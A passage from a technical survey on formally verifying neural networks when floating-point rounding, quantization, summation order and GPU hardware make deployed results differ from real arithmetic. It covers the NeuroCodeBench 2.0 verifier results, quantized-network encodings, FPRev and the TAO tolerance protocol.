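The last input is about 15.0000029. The exact value of SoftSign there rounds to 0.9375 in float32. But the program rounds the denominator first, which puts the quotient below 0.9375 by three quarters of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, so the division returns the float32 number just below 0.9375.

Because of such drops, enclosure methods that evaluate SoftSign only at an interval's endpoints must add a margin for rounding error to cover the float32 program.

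### The function library

SoftSign uses only addition, division and the absolute value, so IEEE 754 determines every result. Sigmoid and tanh usually call an exponential or tanh function from the C math library, math.h. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, so two systems can run the same source code and get results that differ in the last digit. If a threshold falls between the two results, the systems make different decisions. ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, does not specify these details either.

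One remedy is to give the verifier the library's source code, which Manino and colleagues tried with two libraries. MUSL guarantees a correctly rounded square root but only small errors for most other functions, so a specification based on MUSL has to include its code. CORE-MATH returns the correctly rounded result, which is unique for each input, so it always agrees with any other correctly rounded library, however each is implemented. Its algorithms also have formal correctness proofs. However, CORE-MATH has no square root function, and its float32 sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers do not support.

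A verifier without the library code has to assume what the library's mathematical functions can return. CBMC, a verifier for C programs, mostly allows any float32 value, sometimes within a plausible range such as −1 to 1 for cosine. A proof under such loose assumptions is still valid because it covers whatever the real function returns. But CBMC may also report a violation that depends on a value the function never returns.

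### The NeuroCodeBench 2.0 tasks

Manino and colleagues built a benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, to test how well existing software verifiers handle neural network code. It consists of 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a claim about its output, which is true for 450 programs and false for 462. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, included the benchmark in its 2026 edition.

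A benchmark of this kind needs reliable expected answers. Manino and colleagues checked every float32 input for the mathematical and activation functions, and for small networks that approximate a polynomial on the interval from −2 to 3. After finding the input with the largest error, they measured the network's greatest deviation from a straight line near that input. They then wrote three false claims with a tolerance below this deviation and three true claims with a tolerance above it.

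Other answers follow from the way the programs were built. For one group, Manino and colleagues generated logical formulas that they knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable and translated them into ReLU networks. The program allows any input from 0 to 1, but the translation requires each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 enforces this because 0 and 1 are its only solutions in that range.

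The remaining 331 tasks come from VNN-COMP. Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples on the C programs and dropped two of the 208 claims listed as false because they could not reproduce a violation. For the 125 claims listed as true, they had to rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so some of these claims could be false for the float32 program.

I think there is another gap in the argument for the expected answers to the benchmark's 80 tasks on Hopfield networks, which restore flipped signs in a list of numbers. Manino and colleagues assumed that the output never falls when an input rises, so they ran each network only on its lowest and highest inputs. Half of these networks use SoftSign, whose float32 output sometimes falls slightly as its input rises. The drops are tiny enough that the expected answers are probably right, but the argument does not prove them for the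 float32 program.

### How eight verifiers performed

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. In the table, a false proof is a false claim that the verifier accepted, and a false alarm is a true claim that it rejected.

| Verifier | Correct | False proofs | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
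| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms. CBMC supplies an input with each alarm, but Pinaka does not. When Manino and colleagues reran some of CBMC's inputs, the outputs did not violate the claim. PeSCo produced ten false proofs, which are more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee.

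Even CBMC's 371 correct answers call for some caution, because it reported a violation in 426 of its 492 answers, and a program that always reported a violation would be right on 462 of the 912 tasks. ESBMC made no errors, and Manino and colleagues used it to study the effect of network size. They help develop ESBMC, but tested the unmodified version from the 2024 competition.

The verifiers solved 42% of the tasks on single layers, which had at most ten values, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks on networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, and ten of those 16 involved layers of only four neurons. On the VNN-COMP networks, only CBMC solved any tasks, completing 80 of 331.

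Supplying library code brought little overall improvement. The totals below add up the answers of all eight verifiers.

| Library code supplied | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 793 | 225 |
| MUSL | 716 | 95 |
| CORE-MATH | 718 | 103 |

The MUSL code removed many false alarms caused by unspecified functions. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25. But the code also gave the verifiers more to analyze, and three of them returned no answers. PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27.

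A verifier's results can also change between releases. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on these tasks, and an error in one of its proof methods went unnoticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. In 2025 ESBMC solved 231 tasks but produced ten false proofs, and in 2026 it solved 114 without an error.

### Bounding each rounding error inside a solver

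A solver has less work to do if the encoding limits each rounding error instead of reproducing it. If s is the exact result of an operation and M is a proven bound on |s|, the computed result r satisfies

r = s + e, with |e| ≤ u·M,

apart from overflow and the tiny underflow term. These constraints are linear, so a mixed-integer solver can handle them together with the 0-or-1 variables that record the states of the ReLUs. It then looks for the smallest margin over all inputs in the region and all errors within the limits. If that margin is positive, the claim holds for the deployed network. Using one error term for each weighted sum, with a limit based on γₙ, makes the result valid for every summation order.

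For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the error bounds allow the first rounding error to be anywhere from about −1 to 1, so the margin can be anywhere from about 0 to 2. These bounds don't settle the decision, and neither does outward rounding, but the bit-precise encoding does. A violation reported using error bounds can therefore depend on a combination of errors that never occurs, so the user should rerun the program on that input to check it.

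This encoding can still be more precise than Murray's certificate, which subtracts a single rounding allowance from the margin. The solver handles the errors and the ReLU states together, so errors in an inactive neuron do not reach the next layer.

The solver's own arithmetic is a weakness because it is inexact. Solvers usually tolerate constraint violations of up to 10^-6, while the float32 rounding error for a value near 1 is at most about 6·10^-8. A dependable proof therefore needs an exact check of the solver's result, for example with Farkas certificates.

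### Integer and fixed-point networks

Many devices run quantized networks, which replace floating-point numbers with small integers to save time and memory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which mainly runs 8-bit networks. In the fixed-point format Q4.4, an 8-bit integer n stands for n/16. Four bits, including the sign bit, hold the whole part, and the other four hold the fraction.

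A neuron in such a network works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the integer inputs by integer weights and adds the products and the bias.
2. It divides the sum by a power of two and rounds down to a whole number.
3. It clips the result to the allowed range, with zero as the lower limit for a ReLU.

The first step is exact if the hardware provides enough bits for the sum, so the order of the additions does not matter. All the rounding happens in the second step, which is easy to describe exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, do this with two linear inequalities. If v is the value after dividing by 2^F, the rounded value is the whole number z with

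v − c ≤ z ≤ v,

where c is a constant that is at least 1 − 2^-F and less than 1. For example, dividing 55 by 4 gives 13.75. With c = 0.75, z must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13.

Henzinger and colleagues instead use bit-vectors, which represent each integer by its bits. They first compute the range of values that each neuron can take. They then use these ranges to shorten the formula by fixing the variables that can take only one value and giving the others only as many bits as they need. Together with a method for removing redundant parts, this made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than with existing tools.

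Mistry and colleagues compared their encoding with this improved version on 800 robustness questions about images of digits and clothing. Their encoding solved all 800 within the limit of three minutes per question, while the bit-vector encoding left 288 unanswered. Both had median times of about 5 seconds, so the advantage was on the harder questions. On ACAS-Xu, the aircraft networks, an older bit-vector encoding did better, running out of time on 5 of 180 questions, compared with 40 for the mixed-integer encoding on one processor thread and 20 on eight.

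These networks were much larger than those the software verifiers could handle in float32. For one of them, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the mixed-integer encoding settled 92 of 100 questions within an hour each on one thread, and all 100 on eight threads. The older bit-vector encoding settled none of them.

The constraints are exact, but Gurobi solves them in float64 with tolerances. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^-2B for B-bit numbers. If v is a whole number, the wrong answer v − 1 then violates the first inequality by only 2^-2B. This violation is about 0.000015 for 8-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers it is about 2·10^-10, far below the usual tolerance of 10^-6, so a solver could accept v − 1. If all numbers use one format and the shift is 8 bits, choosing c = 1 − 2^-8 would raise the violation to about 0.004.

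The encoding must also match the device exactly. In a worked example, Mistry and colleagues clip 8-bit results to the range from −256 to 255, although their general formula correctly gives −128 to 127. A verifier that used the wider range would check a network that no 8-bit device runs. Q4.4 has only 256 values, so two classes can easily get the same score, and the encoding must include the program's rule for breaking ties.

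### Is a quantized network harder to verify?

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the claim can include logical operations on the output bits. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying ReLU networks in real arithmetic. The hardness result seems to conflict with Alsmann and colleagues' result that verification stays NP-complete for a fixed finite-width format.

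The two theorems treat the number format differently. In the PSPACE proof, the integer width is part of the input, so a few characters, such as "1,000,000 bits", can specify very wide integers. The proof uses these integers to store tables of true-or-false values. If the format is fixed at 8 bits, checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, so the problem is in NP.

Fixed-point networks can still be hard to verify in practice, because rounding turns the ReLU's sloping line into a staircase. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, while methods based on linear programming work best on functions with a few long straight pieces.

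### Results for the unquantized network

A proof about the original network does not carry over to its quantized version, because the rounding errors are much larger. Mistry and colleagues give a small example that computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 1

for x₁ between 2.09375 and 3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. In real arithmetic, y equals x₁ − x₂ + 1, so its smallest value is 2.09375 and the claim "y is at least 2.09375" is true. In Q4.4, the input 2.09375 becomes 33.5 sixteenths, which rounds down to 33. With x₂ = 1, the output is 33/16, or 2.0625, and the claim is false.

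The original network only just satisfies this claim, but quantization can also break a claim that holds by a wider margin. If the threshold were 2.07, the original network would have a margin of at least 0.02375 and the quantized one would still fail. Float32 rounding would be far too small to cause this failure here. Henzinger and colleagues also cite earlier work that found cases in practice where a network's properties changed with the precision.

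If the quantization error has a proven bound, some decisions made in real arithmetic still hold in the quantized network. For example, if quantization changes each score by at most 0.01, a class that wins by more than 0.02 in real arithmetic also wins after quantization. A designer can also start from an error limit and use a mixed-integer solver to choose the number of bits for each part of the network. More fraction bits reduce the rounding error, and enough integer bits prevent overflow.

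The system can also keep the original floating-point network as a backup. Before deployment, a verifier computes an upper bound C on the quantized network's winning margin over all inputs where the two networks choose different classes. If C is 0.8 and the quantized network picks a class with a margin of 1.2, the floating-point network must pick the same class. If the margin is 0.8 or less, the system runs the floating-point network and uses its answer. Every final classification then matches the floating-point network's, if the verifier modelled both networks correctly.

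C is difficult to compute because it has to cover all possible inputs, but an overestimate is safe and only makes the system use the backup more often. The guarantee covers only agreement between the two networks, so if the floating-point network misclassifies an input, the combined system does too.

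## Summation order, precision and hardware

A bit-precise proof holds for one number format and one order of operations. The same weights often run in several formats and orders, because libraries arrange sums for speed and hardware from different makers rounds them differently.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Processors can do many additions at once, so libraries split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the float16 example 0.5 + 512 + 512.5. Adding from left to right gives exactly 1025. If a program adds the last two numbers first, it rounds 1024.5 to 1024, and adding 0.5 then gives 1024 again after rounding. A test for "greater than 1024" therefore succeeds only when the program adds from left to right.

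The order of summation can depend on the processor. Xie and colleagues tested NumPy, a numerical library for Python, on three CPUs. When multiplying an 8-by-8 matrix by a vector on one Intel processor, NumPy added the eight products for each output one after another. On another Intel processor and an AMD processor, it summed the odd-numbered and even-numbered products separately, then added the two totals. If the products are 2^24, 1, −2^24 and five zeros, the first order gives 0 in float32 and the second gives 1.

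On a GPU, the summation order can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the program processes together. With a single input there are few sums, so a library splits each one into many parts to keep the GPU busy. With more inputs, splitting is unnecessary. According to *Detent* (2026), FlashAttention-3, a routine for the attention layers of language models, sets the number of parts based on the batch.

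A server that groups requests from different users can therefore compute different scores for the same request, depending on which other requests arrived at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab. Identical runs can also give different results if parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes such additions as uncommon when language models run.

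Rounding can also differ, because a fused multiply-add rounds once where separate operations round twice. This can change the result of the float32 test x·x − (1 + 2^-11) > 0, for example when x = 1 + 2^-12. With separate operations, the exact product, 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24, lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds to 1 + 2^-11, so the subtraction gives 0 and the test fails. The fused operation keeps the exact product until after the subtraction, so it gives 2^-24 and the test succeeds.

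Some systems replace float32 results smaller than 2^-126 with zero. This usually makes no difference, but later layers can magnify the error. If a neuron multiplies 2^-70 by 2^-60 and the next layer multiplies the result by 2^127, a system that keeps tiny numbers gets 0.125 and one that replaces them with zero gets 0.

Tensor Cores, the matrix units in Nvidia GPUs, depart further from IEEE 754. For 16-bit inputs, they compute the products exactly and add them in groups. Within a group, they align the terms to the scale of the largest, truncate them to a fixed width and add them. The width is at least 24 bits and varies between GPU generations. Xie and colleagues found that each step adds 4 products to the running total on the V100, 8 on the A100 and 16 on the H100. The result can depend on the size of the group but not on the order of terms within it.

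### Intervals in the wrong order

An interval computed with outward rounding always contains the real-arithmetic value. Szász and colleagues proved that it also contains the value the deployed network computes under any rounding mode, if the verifier adds in the same order and number format as the network.

If the orders differ, the interval can miss the deployed value. In float64, the numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, and adding 2^53, 1 and 1 gives these results:

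| Order | Interval | Deployed result, rounding to nearest |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] | 2^53 |
| 2^53 + (1 + 1) | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] | 2^53 + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. A verifier that adds the ones first concludes that the sum exceeds 2^53, which is true in real arithmetic, but a deployed network that adds from left to right gets 2^53 and fails the test.

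Szász and colleagues explain that DeepZ's extra error terms let the verifier use a higher precision or a different rounding mode than the deployed network. They show that these terms do not always cover a different order of additions. For example, if a network adds nine ones to 2^53 one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 2^53. A verifier that adds the ones together first gets a lower bound above that result, even after subtracting the extra terms.

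A verifier could instead look for the summation order that gives the smallest result in the deployed network, because the lower bound of an interval computed in that order holds for every other order. But ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and simple rules such as adding the largest number first do not always find the right one. With 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2^53 + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general, but have not proved it.

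### A classifier whose accuracy depends on the machine

Szász and colleagues modified an MNIST classifier in five ways to test whether such differences matter in running software. Each version classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when it behaves normally and 0.11% when it does not. Of the two versions that respond to precision, one fails in 32-bit arithmetic and works in 64-bit, and the other does the reverse.

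The other three, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, respond to summation order. The table gives their accuracy in eight environments on the same desktop computer. Flux is a machine-learning library for the Julia language.

| Library and processor | Batch size | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
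| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 10 restored Order1's accuracy with PyTorch on the GPU but destroyed it with Flux on the CPU.

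Ten verifier configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepZ, DeepPoly and several versions of CROWN, then checked the first 100 test images at radius 0.1. A verifier passed a test if it certified none of the images. All ten failed on the precision-dependent network and on Order3, and six also failed on Order2. In the failed tests they certified between 94 and 97 images, about as many as for the unmodified classifier.

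All ten passed on Order1, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform in deployment. Order1 also misclassifies the images in real arithmetic, so even a verifier that is sound only for the real-arithmetic network should reject it. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on Order2 to luck, because those methods do not guarantee them.

The precision test produced the clearest false certificates. Nine configurations used 64-bit arithmetic and certified images that the network misclassified when it ran in 32 bits, though their certificates were correct for the network in real arithmetic. The tenth configuration, a 32-bit run of β-CROWN, had to check the version of the network that fails in 64 bits. That version also fails in real arithmetic, so its certificates were false in both 64-bit and real arithmetic.

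The evidence from Order3 is weaker because none of the eight environments made it fail. Its certificates are false for summation orders a machine could use, but nobody observed a machine using one. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should cover such orders anyway, since it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. They designed all five networks to fail, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary networks change their decisions between machines.

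### When a verifier can cover deployment

Szász and colleagues conclude that every verifier they know of is unsound for deployed networks. But they say intervals are sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order and accounts for the network's precision and rounding.

A verifier needs no information about the summation order if its error bound holds for every order. Murray's certificate, published after their study, uses such a bound. For the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1, the γₙ formula gives an error bound of slightly more than 2 on either side of the exact result, 2^53 + 2. This range includes the results of both orders, so the check "greater than 2^53" is undecided. The claim that no verifier is sound for deployment is therefore too strong, although covering every order leaves more decisions undecided.

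The bound covers reordering and fused multiply-adds, but several other changes escape it:

| Change in the deployed network | What the bound would need |
|---|---|
| Replacing tiny results with zero | an absolute error of up to 2^-126 per float32 operation, instead of 2^-150 |
| Truncation in Tensor Cores | the width and group size of the particular GPU |
| TF32, a mode that shortens float32 inputs to 11 binary digits | a larger error for each input, up to 2^-11 |
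| Winograd convolution | a separate analysis, because it computes different products |
| Approximate exponentials and similar functions | a proven error limit for each function |

Truncation can make the error exceed the usual float32 bound even in a five-term sum. Suppose a Tensor Core that keeps 24 bits adds four products, each equal to 1.5, to a running total of 2^24. At that scale the last bit it keeps is worth 2, so it truncates all four products to zero and returns 2^24. The exact sum is 2^24 + 6, so the error is 6, but the bound, γ₅ times the sum of the absolute values, is only about 5.

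Each of the four products can lose almost 2, so a bound designed for this unit would have to allow for an error of nearly 8. The bound is easy to calculate if the manufacturer documents the rounding rules, but Xie and colleagues say the numerical behaviour of these units is undocumented.

### Reproducible kernels

Fixing the summation order in the deployed network makes the verifier's task easier. PyTorch has a setting that selects kernels (GPU routines, such as one that multiplies two matrices) whose results do not vary between identical runs. If an operation is known to give varying results and has no such kernel, PyTorch stops with an error. The setting does not guarantee the same result at every batch size.

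A batch-invariant kernel splits each sum in the same way for every batch, so the result for an input doesn't depend on the batch it is in. *CoRun* (2026) explains that always splitting the sums adds unnecessary work on large batches, while never splitting them leaves much of the GPU idle when there is only one input.

*LLM-42* (2026) measured a language-model server producing 931 tokens (word fragments) per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required reproducible output, the whole batch had to use slower, batch-invariant kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Better kernels may reduce this slowdown. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels and claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that their overhead is negligible when the model generates text.

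Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can depend on the batch if the server switches between kernels according to the batch. *Detent* therefore fixes the information that the server uses to choose a kernel, so that other users' requests cannot influence the choice.

Another solution is exact accumulation, which adds all the terms without rounding and rounds only the final total, so every order gives the same bits. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on training networks with 4-bit numbers, describes this method. The register that holds the total must be wide enough for every possible digit. Products of float32 numbers are multiples of 2^-298 and smaller than 2^256, so they need at least 554 bits, plus a few for carries. Products of float16 numbers need about 80 bits. Xie and colleagues describe order-independent methods as highly inefficient and rarely used in industry, but narrow formats make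 exact accumulation more practical.

Reproducible results can still be wrong. A float64 program that adds 2^53, 1 and 1 from left to right returns 2^53 every time, although the exact sum is 2^53 + 2. But when the order is fixed, the verifier has only one deployed computation to check and can add in the same order.

### Recovering the order by testing

Following a library's summation order requires knowing it, and library developers rarely publish it. FPRev, a tool by Xie and colleagues, works out the order by running the library on specially chosen numbers.

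The tool starts with a list of 1s and replaces two of them with M and −M, where M is 2^127 in float32. Adding 1 to M leaves M unchanged, so any 1 added to M or −M before they cancel is lost, and the result is the number of 1s added afterwards. If the list has eight numbers, with M first and −M third, and the result is 4, then the other four numbers form the smallest group whose sum includes both M and −M. Repeating the test with other pairs of positions reveals the groups within groups, and eventually the whole order.

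FPRev recovers the order of a sum of n terms in between about n and n² runs, whereas trying every possible order would take exponentially many attempts. It also works for Tensor Cores, where its results confirmed the group sizes reported in earlier studies. Xie and colleagues prove that the recovered order is correct, provided the order is fixed and does not depend on the values being added.

The result applies to one library version, processor and problem size, so a new batch size may require a new test. Knowing the summation order also does not establish how the hardware rounds, which other work has investigated separately for Tensor Cores. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the steps of float16 multiplication on Nvidia's Ampere GPUs from experiments. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses a solver to find inputs that distinguish possible designs. For a sum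 of five terms, it shows that the hardware uses three extra bits for carries and proves that a fourth would never change the result. Together, such findings could supply the specification that a bit-precise or interval verifier needs, although the experiments cannot rule out behaviour that no test triggered.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

*TAO* presents a protocol for use when the summation order remains unknown. A user pays a provider to run a network on the provider's GPU and wants to check that the provider ran it. Honest providers with different GPUs get slightly different numbers, so the protocol accepts any result within a tolerance.

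The tolerance applies separately to each operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. If another party reruns the network and gets a result that differs too much, the two sides repeatedly divide the network into smaller pieces until they reach a single operator whose inputs they agree on but whose output they dispute. The protocol then has two ways to judge that output.

*TAO* can compare a result's difference from a reference calculation with a theoretical error bound. The worst-case version of this bound uses the same kind of formula as the γₙ bound and covers every summation order. It assumes IEEE 754 rounding without overflow or underflow, relies on the manufacturer's stated accuracy for functions such as exp, and ignores small second-order terms. In practice, *TAO* prefers a smaller, probabilistic bound with a stated confidence of at least 99.93%, which does not prove that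 the error in a particular run is within the bound.

If the output lies within the theoretical bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes, using stricter empirical thresholds. To set these thresholds, the developers ran each network on 50 inputs using four types of GPU. They recorded the largest differences between GPUs for each operator and multiplied them by 3 as a safety margin. On two language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

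To test the tolerances, the developers simulated a dishonest provider that alters intermediate results to change the network's answer while keeping every operator within its tolerance. They tested BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, which process text, and ResNet-152, which classifies images. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The ranges cover five groups of target answers, divided by how far their scores were below the winning score.

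| Tolerance | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6 | 6.4–12.6 | 0 |
| Probabilistic bound | 0 | 0.6–2.4 | 0 |
| Empirical thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks that succeeded under the worst-case bound show that the final answer can change even when each operator stays within its bound. For those inputs, no certificate based only on the separate bounds could settle the threshold decision. The provider chose the errors deliberately, so the attacks do not show that ordinary rounding would change the answer.

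The empirical thresholds blocked every attack and caused no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs, but because they are based on measurements, they guarantee nothing about untested inputs. Numerical differences caused by a new GPU or library version can also exceed them, and *TAO* acknowledges that honest providers may then face disputes until someone measures the new system.

Two honest providers can still choose different classes when the highest scores are nearly equal. *TAO* suggests a tie-break rule agreed in advance, such as taking the first of the nearly tied classes in a fixed order. This works when both providers find that the gap between the scores is within the tolerance for a near tie. But rounding may put the gap just inside the tolerance on one machine and just outside it on another, so the providers can still disagree.
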